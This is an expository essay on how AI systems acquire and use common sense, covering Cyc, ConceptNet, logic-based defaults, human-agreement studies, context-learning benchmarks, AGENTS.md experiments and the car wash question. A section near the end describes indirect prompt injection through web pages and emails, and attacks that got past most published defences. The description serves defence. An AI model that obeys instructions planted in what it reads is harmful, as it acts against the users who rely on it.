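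Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an archival history that puts the project's cost at $200 million and concludes that it failed because Cyc never began to learn for itself, as Lenat had predicted it would. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder. He agrees with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world, but thinks the project showed that logic alone was not enough.

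Calling Cyc a failure seems fair by Lenat's own test. Cyc still shows that people can write down tens of millions of everyday facts, but it's unclear how much of common sense those facts cover, because Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, never tested Cyc on public benchmarks.

### Volunteers' sentences

Open Mind Common Sense, a project that Push Singh and Marvin Minsky started at the MIT Media Lab, asked the public for everyday facts instead. Its website opened in 2000 and invited visitors to type them in plain English, often by completing a sentence. By 2002 more than 9,000 people had contributed over 450,000 statements. Judges rated about three quarters of a sample largely true. The statements were far less reliable than Cyc's but cost almost nothing to collect.

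The MIT group then turned the sentences into ConceptNet, a network in which labelled links connect short phrases. "You are likely to find a shirt in a closet" becomes

AtLocation(shirt, closet)

A program can follow such links quickly, and anyone can read them. By 2017 ConceptNet had about 21 million links, many of them from dictionaries and other existing collections.

Lenat and Marcus call simple notations like this "baby-talk". They compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". All Swedes have the same king but not the same mother, yet a link from "Swede" to "king" looks just like a link from "Swede" to "mother". The English sentences have the same ambiguity, but readers resolve it with what they know about families and monarchies. Volunteers' sentences therefore work best for a reader that already has some common sense, and no program had any in the early 2000s.

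### Knowledge that models absorb from text

Lenat dismissed learning from text as a "free lunch". Language models have since learned so much from text that many researchers see no need to write common sense down.

A 2021 experiment by Peter West and colleagues marked the change. They started from ATOMIC, a collection of handwritten statements about everyday events, such as what somebody who accepts a job probably wants. They showed GPT-3 a few examples and had it write about 6.5 million more, ten times as many as people had written. A second model, trained on human judgements, filtered out weak statements. With strict filtering, people accepted about 96 per cent of what remained, compared with about 87 per cent of the handwritten statements. West and colleagues called the method symbolic knowledge distillation, because it turns the knowledge in a model's weights back into statements.

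The result undermined the idea that people must supply every such fact to machines, although the filter still relied partly on human judgements. It did not show that GPT-3 would use a fact when a task called for it. A rater can accept "a car must be at the car wash to be washed" without learning whether the model would use that fact when planning the trip.

Language models now also write entries for formal systems. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that translates sentences into formal representations of their meaning. When the program has no entry for a word or concept, a language model drafts one, and the program checks the draft against its existing constraints. Lenat expected Cyc to do something close to this from the mid-1990s, but here the language model supplied the common sense needed for reading.

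Nobody can look up a single fact in a language model's weights, see where it came from and correct it, as they can with an entry in Cyc. Lenat and Marcus suggest using logic and language models to check each other. A model's answer would look suspicious if no logical argument supported it, as would a logical conclusion that resembled almost nothing in human writing.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

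The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns towards that side, and for a given lean the right curve depends on speed:

curvature = g × tan(lean) / speed²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the radius of the curve should be four times as large. Cyclists do this all the time, though few could state the rule, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride.

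Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that common sense is mainly a skill, which people have because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life. Someone in a situation usually sees straight away what matters in it. A program that has only a list of facts needs more facts to work out when the first ones apply, and then more to work out when those apply.

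Lenat and Marcus concede that English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. This matters less for an assistant that only gives advice, which can get by with "clamp it on the rim and turn the handle", than for a robot, which has to know how hard to squeeze.

Tacit knowledge is also a stronger objection to Cyc than to machine learning. A network can learn from pictures or recorded movements without anybody describing them in words, and it may learn a rule that nobody could state. Dreyfus found neural networks more promising than handwritten rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had human bodies and needs.

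### The argument against a list

Much of common sense can be put into words, as Lenat's examples show. There is still an argument that no list of such statements would be enough:

1. Nearly every everyday rule has exceptions, and the exceptions have no end.
2. An action leaves almost everything unchanged, and nobody can state all of it.
3. People rarely write down what is obvious, so a program cannot collect it from text.
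4. Therefore no list, whether people write it or a program collects it, can give a machine common sense.

McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of listing every exception to a common-sense rule. For example, turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or somebody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe, and someone can always think of another exception.

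His reply, in 1980, was a method that lets a program assume that nothing unusual is going on unless it has information to the contrary. He later expressed such rules in this form:

bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) ⇒ flies(x)

The program treats something as abnormal only if its facts imply that it is. Given only that Pingu is a bird, it infers that Pingu flies. If someone then adds that Pingu is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal in this respect, the program withdraws the conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact can never remove an old conclusion.

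Cyc also treats its entries as true by default and attaches each one to a context. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Lenat avoided giving entries numerical probabilities, because dozens of people would have had to invent hundreds of thousands of numbers that were consistent with one another. Instead, Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

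This is a good reply to the first premise, because a driver who has never thought about a potato in the tailpipe still turns the key, and we don't say that the driver lacks common sense. But an AI system still needs information about common exceptions, which someone or something has to supply.

The second premise is McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem. With 50 kinds of action and 1,000 properties that an action might affect, a programmer could need up to 50,000 statements such as "walking to the car does not change its colour". Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1986 that an obvious shortcut, assuming that as little as possible changes, can fail. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The shortcut allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives, because this involves no more changes than the story in which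 the victim dies.

Ray Reiter published a better solution in 1991. For each property, the programmer writes one statement that covers everything that can change it. For the location of a car, it might be:

the car is at p after action a ⇔ a is driving the car to p, or the car was at p before a and a is not driving it away

A thousand properties then need about a thousand statements. The one about the car also answers the car wash question correctly. An owner who walks to the car wash has not driven the car anywhere, so it is still at home when they arrive. The statement leaves out thieves and tow trucks, but a default can cover those.

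Reiter's solution deals with the frame problem as logicians understand it. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, use the name for a wider problem: how a thinker knows which of countless facts and consequences deserve attention. Bar-Hillel raised that worry in 1958, and Reiter's statements do not address it. The statement above is useful to a program that is already working out where the car will be, but the assistants that advised walking apparently did not try to work that out.

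The third premise is usually called reporting bias, a name Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme gave it in 2013. They counted words in a very large collection of text and found "murdered" about seven times as often as "blinked" and nearly 17 times as often as "exhaled". A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing out.

Reporting bias was one of Lenat's reasons for writing entries by hand, and Open Mind Common Sense got round it by asking people directly. Language models can get round it differently, because obvious facts affect what people write even when nobody states them. Hardly anyone writes that barns have no heads, but the sentence about the wet horse makes sense only to a reader who knows it. A model that learns to predict many such sentences can pick up the fact indirectly. In 2020 Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi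 found that this partly worked. The models of the time judged common but rarely mentioned actions better than word counts did, but they overestimated very rare ones.

The argument therefore works against a plain list of rules without exceptions. But Lenat had given up on such rules by 1995, and language models do not use a list.

### Davis and Marcus on objects, space and time

In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accept that language models may have "knowledge of some form". But they argue that explicit reasoning about things that "interact in space and persist in time" is missing. Their essay, from around the turn of 2025, criticises three ways of doing without such reasoning.

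One is physical simulation, as in video games. Davis and Marcus argue that it works well only if the task is to predict something, an accurate physical model exists, the program has accurate measurements, and a precise answer is useful. Everyday problems often fail one of these conditions. If an apple is in a closed lunchbox and somebody puts the lunchbox in a rucksack, anyone can conclude that the apple is in the rucksack without knowing the shape or exact position of any of the three. Davis and Marcus had earlier published a logical model of such reasoning about containers. They call it "hardly elegant" but point out that it works with incomplete information.

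They also doubt that common sense will simply emerge in language models. In Davis's tests, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. The remaining approach is to rely on video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which had trouble showing a person blowing out a candle and a sheet of paper being torn in half. Davis and Marcus describe its videos as more like collages than scenes made of separate objects.

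The evidence about agents came from 175 simulated office tasks, and the best model completed 24 per cent of them. One agent, told to write its answers to answer.docx, filled it with plain text because nobody had mentioned that it was a Word document. Another couldn't find a colleague on the chat system, so it gave a different user that colleague's name.

Most of these examples are out of date. Later models answer the questions about the moon and the pendulum correctly. The 24 per cent figure no longer reflects what agents can do, as they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Sora clips came from its first public release, and newer video generators are better at such scenes.

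But Davis and Marcus had predicted that developers would fix individual examples and that new ones would keep appearing. The car wash question appeared more than a year later, and it requires reasoning about where an object is, which is the kind of reasoning they had in mind. Their diagnosis has therefore held up better than their examples. Their remedy has less support, because models learned to answer the earlier questions without any separate logic for objects, space and time.

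### How far people agree

Anyone who writes common sense down, or tests a machine for it, has to decide what belongs in it. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, asked how much of it people share. They collected 4,407 short statements from news reports, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, ConceptNet, ATOMIC and online volunteers. 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, each rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

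The researchers count a statement as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree. If d is the share of people who agree, and a is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, the score is

m = √(2 × |d − 0.5| × a)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country" (d = 0.86), and 21 expected most others to agree (a = 0.95), which gives a score of 0.83. If people split evenly, the score is zero, whatever they predict. The median statement scored 0.70.

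Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who agreed on a whole set of statements. *Commonsensicality*, an account from their own laboratory, CSSLab, reports that most of these groups contained either few people or few statements. Each person had rated only about 1 per cent of the statements, so the finding depends partly on a model's predictions of their other answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who were good at reading others' emotions matched the majority's views more closely, but age, education and political leaning made no significant difference.

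Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same ratings to question the usual way of testing machines, in which a researcher decides the right answers beforehand. They repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and found that the statements' scores from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of the gap is due to chance, because each half had only 11 or 12 raters per statement, and one person's change of mind would move the term 2 × |d − 0.5| by about 0.17. But people also disagree about some statements. Of 21 people, 12 agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" and nine did not, so an answer key should not treat either answer as correct.

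They then put the same two questions to 35 language models. The score for each person or model combined how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted the majority's view. The median person scored 79.4 per cent, and 25 of the 35 models scored lower. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 per cent, and GPT-5, the newest, scored 75.7 per cent. A version of GPT-4 scored 80.6 per cent, close to the human median, although it had answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly on a conventional multiple-choice test where people average about 92.

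A model can have everyday knowledge and still score low here. In Nguyen and colleagues' detailed results, GPT-5 predicted the majority's view for 79.6 per cent of the statements but shared it for only 71.9 per cent. It lost points for disagreeing with people whose opinion it had predicted correctly.

The choice of statements also affects the results. Raters classed 2,805 of the 4,407 statements as opinions, and some taken from campaign emails, such as "Partisan politics and the democrats have held up real change", are claims few people would call common sense. Facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, and statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about society. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, and a test of such facts can have one answer key.

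A single answer key for questions about social expectations mostly reflects its author's opinions. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of existing tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. They propose instead comparing a machine's answers with the range of answers people give in a particular population. Nearly all of their raters lived in the United States, so the study cannot show how much greater the disagreement would be across countries.

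People also come to disagree about statements as the world changes. According to one of the ConceptNet statements in the study, surfing the web starts with switching on a computer. This was common sense when Open Mind Common Sense began, but many people now use a phone that is already on. A written collection needs to record when and for whom each statement holds. Cyc can record this in its contexts, but a bare link between "surf the web" and "turn on your computer" has no place for it.

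## Do models act on what they are told?

Suppose the shopkeeper tells an ordering assistant that the bakery doesn't deliver on public holidays. If the assistant follows this rule, it won't schedule a delivery for 1 May. If it also works out what the rule implies, it will order extra bread for 30 April without being told to. Even then, telling it the rule may not have improved its work, because it might have learned from past orders that nothing arrives on holidays and ordered the extra bread anyway.

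Experiments have given very different answers depending on which of these they measured.

### CL-bench and invented knowledge

When a model answers correctly, it is hard to tell whether it used its context or already had the knowledge in its weights. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark, CL-bench, to separate the two. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some of it is fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. Some is real material with the facts altered, and the rest comes from obscure or very recent sources. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. About half of the 1,899 tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

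In February 2026 ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 per cent of those, so nearly all its successes depended on what it had just read.

The scoring is strict. Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. In one task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. It still failed, because it didn't give the units of the position data or explain an assumption about the field's direction. A model that met each of 16 requirements 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only

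0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

or 19 per cent of its tasks. GPT-5.1 in fact meets 76 per cent of the individual requirements, according to Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. With independent failures this would give a success rate of about 1 per cent. The true rate is over 20 per cent, largely because failures cluster: some answers meet every requirement and others miss many.

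Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors in failed answers, which often had more than one. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 per cent ignored part of the context, 62 per cent misused part of it, and 35 per cent had the wrong format. Models with higher scores tended to ignore the context less often. But for all ten models, between 60 and 66 per cent of failed answers misused it, so the higher-scoring models seem to have been better at noticing a rule than at working out what it required.

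In one failed answer, Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user demanded an urgent delivery using a function that would bypass the safety checks. The manual contains no such function, and the model rightly refused to use it. It then had to write a safe alternative, but it left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance, which the manual describes, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

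The form of the knowledge mattered too. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved finding and applying written regulations. They did much worse on legal advice, where a model must also weigh evidence and decide whose interests are at stake. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 percentage points lower on these tasks. On average, models solved 11.8 per cent of the tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or reason inside a simulated world. The tasks differ in other ways, but the results give some support for stating a rule rather than leaving a model to infer it.

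Scores have risen only slightly since February among the models with published results. In late September *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reported 27.6 per cent for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi-K3. It leaves out GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may well do better. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But a model could be good at learning from practice and still overlook a sentence in a manual.

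CL-bench has no human baseline either. The experts who wrote its contexts can't fairly take the test, and a newcomer might lack the background to understand the contexts. We therefore can't judge from a score of 27 per cent how far models are from people.

### Rules that the question does not mention

Zhong and colleagues found 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by missing exactly one requirement. In three quarters of these, it missed a local rule about the form of the answer or how to produce it, such as a required order, label or check.

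In one example, a model is asked only to record anomalies in a stream of events, but a rule somewhere in 40,000 tokens of documentation requires the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" for a skipped event number. A model that notices the gap and describes it in its own words fails. About 77 per cent of such rules can't be inferred from the question, but nearly all can be traced to the context.

This helps explain why better searching didn't help much. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, including retrieving relevant passages and having the model review its own answer. None beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than one point. A search based on the question finds passages about event numbers but may well miss the page on how to write the log.

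Having the model list the rules before it answered did help. The lists covered 94 per cent of the local rules that the judge would later check, so the model could find and understand them. In the full method, the model lists the rules, drafts an answer, checks the draft against each rule and corrects its mistakes. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6 to 28.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. Giving the model a list from another task produced worse results than giving it no list, so an extra round of checking alone can't explain the gains.

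The shopkeeper could use the same method by asking the assistant to list every rule about deliveries before it places an order. The list resembles a set of formal constraints, but the rules are still in English and a language model checks whether they are followed. This method makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

### Context files for programming agents

CL-bench tests whether a model can use knowledge it could not otherwise have. In ordinary work, much of what people tell a model is also available to it elsewhere. Software projects are a good place to test this second case, because over 60,000 public projects now include a file of advice for AI agents, usually called AGENTS.md. A typical file describes how the project is organised, which tools to use, how to run the tests and what style the code should follow.

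Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents complete programming tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had provided such a file, and ran four agents on each task with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a smaller GPT-5.1 model and a Qwen model. A task counted as done if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

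The agents acted on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used tools specific to one project 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. The agents also ran more tests and read more of the code when they had a file.

But the work hardly improved. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Model-written files lowered it by 2 points, which could also be due to chance. The extra activity raised the average cost of a task by about 19 per cent with developers' files and 23 per cent with model-written files.

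Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models, using 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53 per cent of runs without a context file and 56 per cent with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 59 per cent without one and 57 per cent with one. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 points.

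Khatri also looked at why the agents failed, focusing on answers that were nearly right. In one task the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another it built a complete optimisation with a subtle bug. A sentence about the project would not have fixed either problem.

One sentence in the file for a project called opshin, a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, visibly changed how Claude Code worked. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per task on average. With the file always in its context, it did so 2.4 times, and its average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The size of the saving is very uncertain because there were only five opshin tasks, but it is easy to see how the warning would lead the agent to run the full set less often.

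A third study found larger savings. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, ran Codex on 124 small changes to ten projects. With an AGENTS.md file, median working time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median amount of text the agent produced fell by 17 per cent. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they checked a sample of 50 to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

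This conflicts with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found, and nobody has fully explained why. Lulla and colleagues tested only changes of up to 100 lines, with files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions. An agent with a small job may gain more from knowing where to look. Khatri measured time and output for Codex, and neither changed by more than 4 per cent, so any saving probably depends on the project and the task.

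### Why a true statement may add nothing

A simple calculation makes sense of both sets of results. Let q be the chance that an agent would find a fact without being told, s its success rate when it has the fact, and r its success rate when it doesn't. If someone states the fact and the agent takes it in, the gain is

gain = (1 − q) × (s − r)

Suppose an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it knows a fact and 40 per cent when it doesn't. Telling it the fact raises its success rate by 20 percentage points if it could never have found the fact alone, but by only one point if it would have found it 95 per cent of the time. If the agent fails for lack of skill, even a true statement won't raise its success rate.

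In CL-bench, the experts invented or altered the knowledge, so q is close to zero and the context makes nearly all the difference. A programming agent, by contrast, can open every file in the project, so it would find the files it needs to change even without an overview of the code. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, eight of the 12 files written by developers contained such an overview, but the agents reached the files they needed to change no sooner with one than without. In the near misses that Khatri examined, s and r are about equal.

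The formula may also explain why developers' files did better than those written by a model, by a statistically significant margin of over four points. A model can include only what it finds in the project, which the next agent can find too. A developer may know something that isn't written down anywhere, such as that a test fails on certain machines for reasons unrelated to the code. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that the project's documentation doesn't already contain.

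Their success measure can miss improvements that the tests don't check. If a developer writes that all dates must follow a certain format and the agent complies, this improves the project, but the tests may pass either way. The agents also worked from detailed task descriptions that a model had written for the experiment, which may have supplied some of the information a context file would normally add. Developers who write hasty requests could benefit more from context files.

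Running a task with and without a statement shows whether the statement adds anything. *Learning to Learn from Context* uses this check to choose training questions. A model answers each question once with a document and once without it. A question passes only if the model meets at least 60 per cent of the requirements with the document and at most 30 per cent without it, with a gap of at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed at the first attempt, even though another model had written them to require the document.

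For the shopkeeper, "sales fall on public holidays" might add little to a forecast based on ten years of daily figures. The news that the street will close next month adds much more, because past sales don't show it.

### Long and crowded contexts

A model can miss a useful sentence in a long context, because attention to any one part can weaken as the context grows. On CL-bench, Dou and colleagues found that most models solved about 25 to 35 per cent of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 had the highest success rate on the longer contexts, at 16.2 per cent. For several models, allowing more reasoning before the answer made a bigger difference with long contexts than with short ones.

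Length is probably not the only cause. A longer manual usually contains more rules to get wrong. The tasks about data and simulations also have the longest inputs on average, and they are hard in any case. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to keep the task the same and add irrelevant text.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It consists of 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3 per cent, and the average was 13.8 per cent. By September, Hy4-preview had reached 21.5 per cent. Success on these tasks was not strongly related to length. In one task, a book club plans a dinner over a long chat in which the date and restaurant keep changing, and the model must work out the final plan and who is coming. In group chats, the models often mixed up who was who and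 what people were referring to.

A long context may also contain statements that later ones have replaced. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark for tracking such changes, as when a variable in a program gets a new value or an object in a novel passes from one character to another. The shopkeeper's notes will have the same problem if one from March gives the bakery's delivery days and another from June changes them. Deleting the old note is safer than relying on the model to work out which applies.

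A page or two of advice seems unlikely to cause much trouble by itself. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and their length had no significant effect on the results. The large losses on CL-bench occur with contexts as long as a short book.

### When a statement contradicts what the model learned

The rule about the bakery probably doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. But suppose the shop is in a country where 1 May is an ordinary working day, while most of the shops the model has read about close that day. The shopkeeper's sentence would then lead to a different forecast from the one the model would make based on its training.

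*Learning to Learn from Context* shows how strongly a model can rely on what it learned in training. One model could answer questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. When the names and numbers in the standard were changed, its score fell to nearly zero because it kept giving the original ones. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark with both images and text, notes that models given the same context vary in how well they avoid overriding it with what they already know.

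In 2025 Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze compared tasks that needed different amounts of knowledge. When a passage contradicted what a model had learned, performance suffered little if the model only had to copy or extract something from the passage. It suffered more if the model had to combine the passage with its own knowledge, and telling the model to ignore that knowledge did not fully work. Models relied more on the passage when it explained why it differed from what they had learned. The shopkeeper would therefore do better to write "1 May is a normal working day here, although many other countries have a holiday" than just "we are open on 1 May".

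However, models sometimes follow the text they are given over what they learned in training. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave models passages containing deliberate errors, such as a wrong drug dose. When a model's own answer had been right, it switched to the wrong one over 60 per cent of the time. It was less likely to switch when the error was extreme or when its confidence in its first answer had been high. In the experiments with column names, the models' answers similarly depended on both their training and the examples that contradicted it.

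This is roughly what we would want from a model that treats statements as evidence, but it is less desirable when the speaker is the authority on the subject. The shopkeeper knows whether the shop is open on 1 May, so the model should accept the shopkeeper's statement, whatever it has learned about other shops.

Training can make a model rely more on the context and less on what it already knows. *Learning to Learn from Context* finetuned a fairly small Qwen model on 9,625 questions about documents with altered names and numbers, so that old knowledge was of little use. The model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent, and further training with rewards for meeting requirements raised it to 24.6, slightly above the score of a Qwen model nearly 70 times its size. After the finetuning, its score on a separate test of following precise instructions rose from 57.7 to 71.7, while its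 score on a test of factual recall fell from 20.9 to 18.7. Some of the gain must come from practice with long documents, so the experiment can't show how much comes from relying less on old knowledge.

### Errors and planted instructions

A model that readily accepts new knowledge will also accept mistakes. CL-bench rewards a model for applying the laws of a country that doesn't exist, and the same ability would let it apply a false statement about a real one. An agent that uses a tool a hundred times more often because a file mentions it will presumably do so even when the file is out of date. A model can't tell that a sentence is wrong from its wording alone, and the person who wrote it may have left years ago.

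Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger. When an assistant reads emails, web pages or shared files, text by strangers enters the same context as its user's requests, and the model may follow instructions in that text. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted in a web page could redirect an assistant that merely read the page. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

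Formal systems are less likely to treat information as a command, because a program that expects a list of holidays will reject anything that isn't a date. A language model has no fixed boundary between information and commands, and people value it partly because they can mix facts, requests and afterthoughts in one message.

Developers train models to give more weight to the user's instructions than to text in a document, and they add filters that look for suspicious passages. These measures help, but a determined attacker can often get past them. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

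A model that never followed instructions in documents would still be unsafe, because a false statement can cause harm on its own. If an email falsely gives a new bank account for the bakery, an assistant that accepts it will send the next payment to the wrong place, even though the email contains no instruction. The more reliable protections lie outside the text. The shopkeeper can limit who may add to the assistant's notes, record where each note came from, and require a person to approve any payment to a new account.

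## Is common sense missing from models, or present and unused?

An assistant that tells its user to walk to the car wash may never have learned that a car has to be there to be washed, or it may have learned this and failed to apply it. Anyone trying to fix the problem in plain language has to supply the fact in the first case, but in the second only has to get the model to use it at the right moment.

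### Tests that asked for the fact directly

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema as a test of common sense. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, like Lenat's sentences about the police and the demonstrators. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big. Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque expected that a program would have to know something about sizes and containers to get both right.

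By 2019 language models were answering about 90 per cent of the original schemas correctly, but some of the schemas could be solved from word associations alone. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can pick the lions just because "lion" and "predator" often occur together. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered out problems of this kind to make a new collection, WinoGrande. The best models of the time scored between 59 and 79 per cent on it, depending on how many examples they had trained on, while people scored 94. Later models closed most of this gap.

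CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, both from 2019, followed the same pattern. CommonsenseQA bases its questions on links in ConceptNet. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the options include a waterfall, a bridge and a pebble. People got 89 per cent right and the best model 56. HellaSwag asks which of four endings fits a short description. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled other programs. People scored over 95 per cent and models under 50, but by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 95. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) notes that leading models now come close to people on most tests of this generation.

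The high scores were weaker evidence of common sense than they seemed. The questions had been online for years, so models may have seen them in training. Models could also use clues in the answer options. In 2025 Pavel Chizhov and colleagues gave models the HellaSwag endings without the descriptions, and over 65 per cent of the models' choices were the same as with the descriptions.

Even a perfect score on a clean version of CommonsenseQA wouldn't show whether a model would get the car wash case right. CommonsenseQA questions directly test the fact the model needs, and they include the right answer among the options. Someone planning a trip to the car wash doesn't ask whether the car has to come along, so the model has to supply that fact unprompted.

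### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has over 200 questions that hide the relevant fact behind details. They cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. In one public question, someone keeps adding ice cubes to a frying pan while an egg cooks in it, and the reader has to say how many whole cubes are left. The question includes numbers that make it look like an arithmetic problem, but the answer is zero because the ice has melted.

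The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7 per cent. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. An older version of the benchmark's website lists 41.7 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 76.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led in November 2025. Claude Fable later reached 81.9 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 then passed the human baseline with about 86 per cent, according to Tabbit, a browser company that collects benchmark results. The benchmark's makers have now crossed out the statement on their website that people outperform every model.

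The baseline was never very precise. It comes from nine people, who each answered 25 questions, or 225 answers in all. Even if we treat these as independent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

or about five percentage points either way. Fable 5.1 is therefore level with the nine people rather than clearly ahead of them. Nine other people could easily have scored 80 or 88.

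### The car wash question in February 2026

In the Mastodon post of 15 February 2026, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Within days, the company Opper AI had asked 53 models the same question, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Jo develops a program that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it answered "drive" while the assistants on their own answered "walk". To find out why, Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. With no other instructions, the model recommended walking every time.

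In about 70 per cent of the wrong answers across Jo's prompts, the model treated the question as one about distance, reasoning that 100 metres takes a minute or two on foot. About 20 per cent added other reasons, such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10 per cent, the model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One said, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

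After each failure Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, the model then corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model had the fact all along, because the question nearly contains the answer and assistants tend to back down when users object. Jo acknowledges that a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better test.

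Tang tested whether the failure was limited to car washes. BrainBench has 100 questions in 20 categories, one of which covers errands where an object has to make the trip. One question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40 per cent in this category, and GPT-4o got every question wrong. Across all categories, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3 per cent. Extended reasoning added only about three points and lowered scores in some categories.

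BrainBench has no human baseline, and some of its answers are debatable. For example, one question is whether someone whose internet is down should google the problem or call the provider. The official answer is to call, but many people would search on their phone.

### Asking the question twice

A correct answer to the car wash question can also mislead. A model says "drive" if it has noticed that the car must come along, but it also says "drive" if it simply prefers driving. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues separate the two by asking each question in two versions. In the active version the hidden constraint applies, as when the user wants the car washed. In the removed version it doesn't, as when the user wants a gift card from the same car wash. They then compute the model's selectivity:

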